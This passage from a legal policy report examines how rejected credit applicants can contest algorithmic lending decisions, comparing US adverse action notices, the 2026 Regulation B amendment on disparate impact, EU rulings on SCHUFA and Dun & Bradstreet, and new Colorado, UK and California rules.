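Ruth might well benefit from a model that counted her rent and telephone bills, but a lender can use new data without an unexplainable model, since rent payments can go into a simple scorecard. Relaxing the rule would also remove the only part of a refusal that an applicant can challenge in court without proving discrimination.

### Missing FCRA disclosures

Applicants generally cannot sue over the other part of the letter, the FCRA disclosures about the bureau and the credit score. Congress amended the law in 2003 to leave enforcement of these duties to federal agencies. The amendment is in a subsection about a different kind of notice, so some trial judges thought it covered only that kind. In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), an appeals court held that the amendment covers the whole section on lenders' notices, because it refers to "this section". Most courts have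 agreed.

Owen could sue if his lender left out a principal reason, but he could only complain to an agency if the lender left out the bureau's name, which he needs to find and dispute the false entry. He can still sue the bureau over a bad reinvestigation, but he has to find the right bureau first.

### What a right to contest would require

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest decisions made by AI. They model this right on due process, adapted to decisions that computers make in large numbers. They also want AI systems to be tested and audited, but they don't think that is enough.

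Laws that let people contest decisions differ in two ways. First, a law can set precise rules for a challenge, with deadlines and steps, or a broad standard that companies have to interpret. Second, it can cover only the procedure, or it can also give people substantive rights that determine when a challenge should succeed. European data protection law, for example, sets a broad procedural standard.

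American law gives credit card holders a detailed procedure for disputing a bill, which rejected applicants largely lack. A cardholder who finds a billing error has 60 days to report it in writing. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. It cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, so a cardholder knows what she has to show.

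The FCRA gives Owen fairly precise procedural rules and one substantive right, to have false or unverifiable entries removed from his credit report. He has no such rules or right for contesting the refusal itself. A right to contest it would need a deadline, a person with the power to reverse the decision, and some standard for when that person should do so.

The standard for deciding a challenge is the hardest part to set. A wrong entry or a miscalculation is a clear enough ground, but it is less clear whether Ruth should win if she shows that she moved for a steady job. If the reviewer can only check whether the lender followed its own rule, she will lose. A reviewer with no standard, however, might favour whoever argues best. A middle course would let the reviewer approve her if she offered relevant evidence that the scorecard had not counted.

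### Letting applicants test the decision

A reviewer could do little for an applicant who had no evidence to offer. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that this lack of evidence is the main weakness of existing law. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high relative to her income cannot check the lender's calculation, find out whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with other people's.

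Stewart's proposal, published in March, is to let people put altered versions of their own application into the system that refused them. For Owen it would work roughly like this:

1. He asks for access within 30 days of the refusal.
2. The lender gives him a test version of the model that refused him, even if it has since adopted a new one.
3. He enters his application again without the late payment, and the system returns a score of 220.
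4. He files an appeal with this result, and the lender has to justify the refusal to an independent adjudicator.

This differs from a counterfactual explanation because Owen chooses what to change, so the lender cannot steer him towards paying off his cards and away from the false entry.

An applicant would have grounds for an appeal if a change turned her refusal into an approval, or if it moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than five if she was already near the cutoff. She would also have grounds if a series of at least three changes had effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination. Stewart offers these numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust. An appeal could still fail if the lender had a good explanation.

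To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, in areas including credit, employment and policing. Challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where the challengers had some access to evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 where they had none.

The gap is very large, but it is weak evidence of what access would do for Owen. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, and courts may also be more likely to order companies to hand over evidence in those cases. Stewart acknowledges both problems and does not claim that access caused the successes. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. People with specific claims would be expected to win more often anyway. The better argument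 for the proposal is that Owen cannot prove his point without seeing the calculation.

Lenders would worry first about gaming. If Ruth learned that two years at an address would get her the loan, she might claim two years on her next application. Stewart replies that each person would get only 50 tests, and that civil rights groups have sent testers to landlords since 1968 despite similar worries. A lender can also ask for proof of address, and lying to a bank on a loan application is a federal crime. The risk seems manageable for facts that lenders can verify, but greater for those they take on trust.

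Lenders could cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests, require lenders to log any difference between the two versions, and punish those that treat test applications differently.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Stewart answers that applicants would see scores but never the model, and that 50 tests are too few to map it. Fifty may be too few for a model with hundreds of inputs, but they are enough for a scorecard like Owen's. If each of its six items has five bands, he can work out the difference in points between the bands of each item with 25 tests, one for his starting score and four for each item. Lenders with the simplest models would have the least protection, which might push some of them towards complicated ones.

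Applicants could also pool their results. A thousand people with 50 tests each could run 50,000 tests between them, and Stewart wants applicants to share patterns to detect systematic problems. Regulators would have to decide whether a lender's interest in secrecy outweighs that benefit. For a simple scorecard, it is hard to see why it should, since the lender could still compete on its rates and service.

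Stewart compares the cost of the proposal with that of FCRA disputes, which number about 8 million a year and cost $5 to $10 each to handle, or $40 million to $80 million a year across the industry. The number of disputes may be out of date, since the CFPB gave about the same figure for 2011. The recent surge in complaints also shows how quickly demand can grow once credit repair firms get involved, and an independent adjudicator would cost much more per case than a routine dispute. Lenders could reduce the expense by running standard tests automatically and sending the applicant a short report, which Stewart also recommends for people who would not know what to test.

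Owen would gain a lot from this, because he could show that one false entry decided his case. It is less clear how much Ruth would gain. She could find out how many years in Dayton would have been enough, which her letter did not tell her. But Stewart mostly has in mind changes that should not affect a fair assessment, such as a different way of writing a name, and a lender would say that length of residence should affect it. Ruth's test would show exactly how the rule excluded her, but she would still need a reason to say the rule was wrong.

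## Whether stated reasons expose discrimination

Few lenders would tell an applicant in writing that they rejected her because she is a woman. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments relied on this when it predicted that a duty to explain would discourage discrimination. A loan officer who knows he must give a reason may decide the application on its merits. If he discriminates anyway, he has to put a false reason in writing, and the applicant may be able to use it against the lender.

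This theory suits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It suits disparate impact much less well, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, because every letter the lender sends may be true.

### A false reason as evidence

Nadia, a hypothetical applicant, was born in Algeria. A loan officer who dislikes lending to foreigners rejects her and gives "Length of employment" as the reason. She has worked at the same hospital for nine years, and her payslips show that this reason is false. Lawyers call a false reason given to hide an unlawful one a pretext.

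The law on pretext comes mostly from employment cases. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the worker first shows facts that make discrimination plausible, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the worker then tries to show that the reason is a pretext. The Supreme Court later held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination from a false explanation, but *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) does not require it to, since employers also lie to hide things that are embarrassing but legal. Federal courts have often applied these steps in credit cases.

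The notice helps Nadia because it commits the lender to a reason before anyone threatens to sue. If the lender's lawyers later argue that her debts were too high, she can ask why the notice didn't mention them.

A more careful officer would have picked a reason that was true of her, which is usually easy because almost every applicant falls short on something. Suppose Nadia had been in her job for only eleven months. The officer could then cite "length of employment" even if that wasn't why she was rejected. To prove it wasn't, she would need to find people the officer approved who had been in their jobs for just as short a time. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), a federal appeals court noted that a worker can usually compare herself with whoever got the job, but a loan applicant seldom has such a rival.

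A false reason is weaker evidence of discrimination when the lender uses a complex machine learning model. A loan officer who gives a reason that played no part in his decision is probably hiding something. When a lender with a complex model gives such a reason, the more likely cause is an error in its explanation tool, since some of the tools Blattner and Spiess tested did little better than chance. The lender has still broken the notice rules, but the error is little evidence of its motives, and a less accurate tool perversely gives it a better excuse.

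### A proxy that the lender admits to using

Marcus, another invented applicant, is a Black graduate who wants to refinance his student loans. His lender's model uses the share of former students at his college who defaulted on theirs. The lender refuses him and correctly gives "Default rate at college attended" as the main reason.

The factor is also a proxy for race, because Black and white students tend to go to different colleges. Marcus might guess this, and a civil rights lawyer certainly would. The notice therefore reveals the proxy, but neither of them can tell from it how much the factor counted or how other Black applicants fared.

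Whether the lender broke the law depends on why it chose to use college default rates, but Marcus would get the same letter whatever the reason. If the lender chose them in order to turn Black applicants away, that is disparate treatment by proxy. Marcus would have to rely on disparate impact if the lender chose them because they predict repayment and merely knows that they hurt Black applicants more.

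He can spot the proxy only because he knows something about colleges and race. Such knowledge doesn't help with the stranger patterns that worry Selbst and Barocas, which machine learning is best at finding. A model might also infer an applicant's race from dozens of facts that each look harmless, and a letter with four reasons would name at most four of them.

Even an obvious proxy may be lawful. The two reasons Ruth was given, short residence and limited credit experience, both correlate with youth. But her lender may score youth directly if its system is statistically sound, so pointing out the proxy would not help her.

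### True letters and unequal refusals

Suppose that nobody at Ruth's lender wants to discriminate and that its scorecard leaves out race. A thousand white people and a thousand Black people apply. The table uses invented numbers to compare the lender's scorecard with an alternative that replaces length of residence with a record of rent payments.

| Scorecard | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused | Approved borrowers who default |
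|---|---|---|---|
| With length of residence | 200 | 350 | 5% |
| With rent payments instead | 240 | 310 | 5% |

Until July 2026, the official comments on Regulation B described an "effects test" for such cases. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. Ruth's lender would have had trouble passing this test, because the other scorecard refuses the same number of people, predicts default equally well and halves the gap.

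Ruth's letter contains none of the figures in the table. Its stated reason, "Length of residence," identifies a practice that someone could challenge, but it would read the same if the lender refused both groups at the same rate.

Even a complete set of refusal letters would not show whether lenders refuse Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, because the letters leave out everyone who was approved. If a journalist obtained all 550 letters and knew the race of every recipient, she would count 350 to Black applicants and 200 to white applicants. But if 1,750 Black people and 1,000 white people had applied, the refusal rate would be 20% for both groups. The letters also leave out people who asked for one loan and accepted a more expensive one, because Regulation B does not count an accepted counteroffer as adverse action.

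The journalist would also struggle to find out the recipients' race. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants for ordinary personal loans about their race, so investigators have to estimate it from names and addresses. Mortgage lenders must collect it, which is one reason studies of lending discrimination so often concern mortgages.

### Whether the notice has failed

The legal scholar John Matheson titled his 1984 article on ECOA *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act: A Functional Failure*. It is hard to disagree if the notice is supposed to let applicants catch discrimination by themselves. Nadia can catch a lender who lies carelessly, but she will probably miss one who lies carefully. Neither Marcus nor Ruth can learn from a letter how a rule affects other people.

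Selbst and Barocas object that an accurate account of a rule doesn't show whether the rule is justified. This objection would hold even if every notice were perfect. They regard explanations of a model as necessary but not sufficient for enforcing discrimination law.

Defenders of the notice can reply that examiners and lawyers use it too. Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months, along with the reasons they gave. An examiner can pull every refusal for "length of employment" and check whether the same lender approved people who had held their jobs for less time. A lawyer who gets a lawsuit past its early stages can demand the same files. Such a comparison might catch Nadia's careful officer because he had to settle on a reason when he made the decision.

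This reply is good, but it mostly supports the duty to record reasons, since an examiner could compare the files just as well if the lender had never sent the letters. Sending them matters because a regulator may not be checking, and a complaint often has to come from an applicant who thinks her letter looks wrong.

The duty to state reasons may also make developers reconsider using a variable like "Default rate at college attended". But nobody would be embarrassed to list "Length of residence" as a reason, so this pressure, like the applicant's own suspicion, arises mainly with factors that already look bad.

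Selbst and Barocas therefore propose that lenders document how they built the model, including the constraints they worked under. When intuition can't settle whether a rule is reasonable, they think a lender can sometimes justify the rule by showing that it built the model carefully. This file would contain information that a list of principal reasons could not. For Ruth's lender, it would show whether anyone tried replacing residence with rent payments, how that affected refusal rates, and why the lender kept residence. For Marcus's lender, it might show whether anyone had noticed the link between colleges and race, and what they said about it.

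Lenders would write these files knowing that a court might read them, so some would reveal little. A lender might also avoid testing its model for unequal results if a bad result would become evidence against it. The law would have to make failing to test at least as risky as testing. Someone outside the lender, preferably a regulator, would also need access to the file, as Selbst and Barocas propose.

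### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB published an amendment to Regulation B on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The regulation had referred to the effects test since 1977. It now says that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under the new official comment, using a neutral factor is illegal only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. The amendment did not change the duty to send adverse action notices or the record-keeping rules, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out.

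The Bureau's main argument in its final rule is about ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives, provided this fits the law's purpose. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the Bureau finds no reference to consequences in that language.

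| Law | Key wording | Does it cover disparate impact, according to the Supreme Court? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, on employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (1971) |
| Fair Housing Act, on sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, on home loans | "discriminate … because of" | Yes (2015) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, on hiring and pay | "discriminate … because of" | No (2005) |
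| ECOA | "discriminate … on the basis of" | Not decided |

The row on home loans is difficult for the Bureau to explain, because that provision is also about lending and has no wording about effects, yet it covers disparate impact. The Bureau replies that the same section of the Fair Housing Act lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, an exemption that would be pointless unless using neutral factors could otherwise break the law. By contrast, ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for scoring age, only excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. This reading is reasonable, but it gives two lending laws with very similar wording opposite meanings on disparate impact.

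The Senate report of 1976 stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The original effects test was based entirely on such committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to outweigh the statute's text.

The Bureau also raises a constitutional concern that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may adjust their rules to balance results by race, which could itself mean treating people differently because of race. In the scorecard example above, if Ruth's lender switched to rent payments to narrow the gap, it would refuse 40 more white applicants. But the new scorecard would apply the same rule to everyone, and the old one gave those 40 people no stronger claim to a loan, because it predicted default no better. Some opponents of the amendment also told the Bureau that it had offered no examples of lenders taking race into account to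 avoid these claims.

### The critics and the lawsuits

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group, sued on 27 May with three other plaintiffs. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in 1971 when it first recognised disparate impact. The Bureau answers that the Court also used "because of" in that case with no apparent difference in meaning, so little seems to depend on the phrase.

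The plaintiffs are stronger on history. They point out that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither. They also warn that automated models can "bake in" past discrimination without anyone intending it. Two plaintiffs sell fair-lending analysis to lenders and say they have already lost work because of the change, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

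*Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (National Association of Consumer Advocates, 2025) gives examples of lenders that analysed their practices for disparate impact and made them fairer as a result.

Courts don't have to accept the Bureau's reading, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Lower-court decisions offer little guidance. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found, without analysing ECOA's text, that it covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the question.

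The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amendment is in force while the case continues. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will finish filing their arguments on 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority there may well side with the Bureau. The October lawsuit that Rouzer describes, brought by the National Urban League and a state association of community developers, is before the federal court in Massachusetts. Like the first, it also challenges the Bureau's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

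### What an honest notice is now worth

The amendment makes little difference to Nadia. Her case was always about intent, and a false reason is as useful to her as before.

Marcus has lost much more. Before July, his letter identified a practice that a lawyer could challenge for its effects, and a federal regulation supported that claim. Now the lawyer must either persuade a court that the Bureau has misread ECOA or prove that the lender meant to disadvantage Black applicants. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the Bureau's comment the same way, showing that the lender knew of the harm won't be enough. The lender's candour may even count in its favour, since a lender that intended to discriminate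 usually wouldn't disclose how.

For most loans other than mortgages, federal rules require a lender to disclose a proxy that was a principal reason for its decision, but the lender can keep using the proxy unless someone can prove intent to discriminate. The Bureau correctly stresses that proxies and pretexts for intentional discrimination remain unlawful, but the evidence of intent is in the lender's files and seldom appears in a notice.

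The change may also lead lenders to produce less evidence about themselves. Some asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders that make mortgages or operate in certain states still have good reason to run these checks, because they can still face disparate-impact claims.

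### State law and the Earnest settlement

A notice that reveals a proxy helps a rejected applicant more in some states than in others. NCLC finds that every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. Not all state laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. The trade newspaper American Banker, in *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, calls this mix of state laws a "compliance minefield" for banks.

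Massachusetts had already brought a case very like Marcus's against the student lender Earnest Operations, which agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this had a disparate impact for one product, making Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or given worse terms. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

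The state did allege that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices that prevented applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. National Law Review adds that the notices allegedly failed to give the real basis for refusals because of limitations in the design of Earnest's system. That sounds like a technical failure rather than a pretext. Nothing in the Attorney General's announcement suggests that Earnest used false reasons to hide discrimination or that a suspicious letter started the investigation. An applicant whose letter left out the college default rate would have had no reason to suspect that it was a factor.

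The state also alleged problems that even an accurate notice would not have revealed. It said that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff. If those staff had favoured some groups, the models could have learned to do the same, and Earnest's letters would have listed only the factors the models used to reproduce the staff's decisions.

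Under the settlement, Earnest had to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI, test its lending for fairness every year and report to the Attorney General. The state treated the failure to test as a violation in its own right, so a lender in Massachusetts can't protect itself by not testing.

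## Laws that give an explicit right to contest

If Ruth lived in Leipzig instead of Dayton, and a computer alone had refused her loan, she could require the lender to have a person review the refusal, hear her side and consider her challenge. That right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. A newer European consumer credit law has given refused borrowers a similar right since 20 November 2026, and Colorado will give them one from 1 January 2027. These laws provide a procedure that American federal law lacks, but they mostly do not specify when a challenge should succeed.

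### When a computer may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions hold. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her to a similar degree. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The EU's highest court reads the article's "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, with three exceptions. A firm may let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let Ruth obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.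 Firms also face strict limits on using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, in these decisions.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Oddly, this means it would give Ruth a right to contest a refusal by a well-tested model, but not a careless refusal by a loan officer who really weighed her application.

To contest a decision, she also needs information about it. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which has less legal force, and scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to one. In 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt, who proposed counterfactual explanations for credit refusals, argued together with the philosopher Luciano Floridi that it did not. Two cases about credit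 scores have since largely settled the question.

### When a score is itself the decision

In July 2018 a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by OQ, and she had kept up with her mortgage payments.

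OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ could not get a full explanation from the bank either, because the bank had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ challenged the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg.

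In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, firms could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between two companies.

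American law makes the opposite assumption, since Ruth's letter must tell her that the bureau did not make the decision.

The Court did not hold that every score is a decision, and German courts have disagreed about when one is, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. Several lower courts took a broad view. A court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive, and one in Bamberg awarded the claimant €1,000. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the decision, and dismissed claims that lacked it.

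A claimant's chance of getting an explanation of a credit score can depend on whether the court finds an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court held that SCHUFA had to explain which data went into the score, how, and with what weight, and rejected its trade-secrecy defence. The court presumed that the score had been decisive unless SCHUFA proved otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Earlier the same month, LG München II (2025) held that no explanation of a score's logic is due without an automated decision under Article 22, and it also accepted the trade-secrecy defence.

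The higher courts' approach is hard on applicants. To prove that the score decided her case, an applicant needs to know how the bank used it, and she is asking for an explanation partly because she doesn't know.

### Refused a phone for ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The explanation was unconvincing because this score contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

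In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency gave CK nothing more, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. The Vienna court asked an expert what she would need, and the expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true.

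This is nearly everything that Owen would need to check his own refusal. On a scorecard, the values and ranges are the points table.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a real right to an explanation. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do so even if the calculation is complex. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her, it must explain the difference.

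The Court based this right on the right to contest. It reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their rights to express a view on it and challenge it. ECOA, by contrast, gives applicants reasons but no procedure for using them to contest the decision.

One passage in the judgment may weaken the right in practice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A firm giving this kind of counterfactual explanation could mention only changes that make the decision look sensible. On a stricter reading, the explanation would have to cover all the data the firm took into account. The firm would then have to tell Ruth that a longer residence would have got her the loan, even though she cannot lengthen it.

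The Court was firmer on trade secrets. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. This procedure would let a judge compare CK's score with other people's without showing her their files. Owen, by contrast, has no right to have anyone check an American lender's choice between two lawful lists of reasons.

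### What SCHUFA had to tell OQ

After both judgments, OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled for her on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the bank had refused her. PPC Land reports that the 137-page decision requires SCHUFA to explain:

- which kinds of her data it used, and whether these included her neighbourhood
- how much each mattered, starting with the most influential
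- how changes in the data would have altered her score
- why those kinds of data help predict repayment
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may keep its formulas and its statistical comparison groups secret.

The fourth item is the most unusual. Selbst and Barocas criticize the GDPR, as they do American notices, for doing little to help people judge whether a rule makes sense. The Wiesbaden court interpreted the GDPR as requiring more. Under that reading, if Ruth lived in Germany, she could ask why five months in a flat predicts that she will default, and citing the scorecard would not be an adequate answer. The true answer might still be only that people who moved recently have defaulted more often, but she would at least have a claim to dispute.

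When the case began, German law also limited the factors a score could use. Scorers had to use a recognised statistical method to show that their data were relevant, and they could not base a score on an address alone.

The remedy was weaker than the explanation, because the court ordered the Hesse authority to act against SCHUFA but let it choose how, and allowed appeals. The bank that had refused OQ in 2018 did not have to reconsider her. SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would replace more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria, each worth a stated number of points, so that people could work out their own scores. If a bureau with records on 68 million people can publish how it awards points, it is harder for an American lender to justify withholding Owen's points from him.

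### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive removes the problem with "solely" because the rights in its Article 18(8) arise when a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The borrower may ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She may also give her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and the rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

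This fits ordinary lending much better than Article 22. A bank can no longer avoid a review by arguing that the score was only one of several things an officer looked at. Where relevant, the lender must also tell a refused borrower that it assessed her automatically, that she can have a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. The nearest American equivalent is Denise's right to have a lender consider her illness, but American notices do not have to mention it.

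The directive also bars lenders from using sensitive data or information from social networks to assess creditworthiness. They may still consider length of residence and length of credit history. The lender carries out the review itself, and it might confirm every refusal after talking with the applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation but no right to a review. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The firm using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so for most borrowers it will be a fallback.

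The timing of Article 86 is also uncertain. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The postponement would also cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends.

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR that month. One would clarify that a firm can call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. PPC Land expected the legislative process to take years.

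### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version, in force since February 2026, drops the general ban on making significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. Firms may now make such decisions on almost any lawful basis, though strict limits remain for sensitive data.

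The firm must still give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Lenders now need less justification for automating the decision, but this may change little for a British applicant like Ruth, because a lender could usually have relied on the contract exception before.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The company xAI had sued over the original law, and a federal court paused its enforcement in April 2026, according to National Law Review. The replacement dropped the duties to manage risks and assess a system's impact, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, calls burdensome. The remaining provisions mainly cover telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond.

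The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing and several other matters made on or after 1 January 2027. It applies if an automated system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A score that an officer takes seriously would therefore count, as it would under the European directive.

If Ruth lived in Denver and applied next year, she would get three things:

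1. Before the decision, a notice that the lender uses such a system. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a refusal, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it, with a simple way to ask for more. On request, she could learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used.
3. If she asks, instructions for obtaining her data and correcting factual errors, and an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", as far as this is commercially reasonable.

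Crosman (2026), in the American Banker article *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, summarises the law as requiring banks to show customers all the data AI used to refuse a loan, not just describe it.

The correction right covers facts, not predictions or scores. Unlike an FCRA dispute, it would let Owen have a wrongly recorded late payment fixed whether or not the mistake came from a credit bureau. Ruth has nothing to correct, so the human review matters most for her.

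The law requires the reviewer to be trained and to have authority to override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, not simply default to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. Such a reviewer could consider Ruth's steady job and override the decision, though the law does not specify how much weight to give it.

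The phrase "commercially reasonable" could greatly weaken this right, since a review costs money and a lender might call it unreasonable for a small loan. On 2 December, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that Colorado's Department of Law had adopted rules spelling out when companies can decline a request. The rules also extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, so people who already have a loan gain some protection.

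A notice under ECOA, and under the FCRA where that applies, satisfies Colorado's notice duty if it also includes what Colorado requires. Ruth's letter would not, because it doesn't mention human review. Her lender could add a short paragraph to it instead of sending a second letter. The lender would still owe her correction and review, because a federal notice can satisfy only the notice duty.

The two laws could work well together because each provides something the other lacks. ECOA requires the lender to tell Ruth which factors mattered most, and Colorado's law gives her someone to dispute the decision with.

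Colorado's law is weak on enforcement. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, so Ruth could not sue a lender that ignored her request. A company also generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, if a fix seems possible. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

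### Why California's rules rarely reach lenders

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, including those about lending, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. This threshold is closer to Europe's "solely" standard than to Colorado's test.

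A consumer can ask how the system's logic applied to her and what the outcome was. She can also opt out of automated decisions, a right that neither Colorado law nor ECOA provides. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a person who considers what she submits and has authority to overturn the decision.

Most refused borrowers will not get these rights, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law and much of the information covered by the FCRA. Those exemptions cover most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant. The rules, though generous to borrowers on paper, will therefore mainly help people applying for jobs, housing or places on courses.

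### The laws compared

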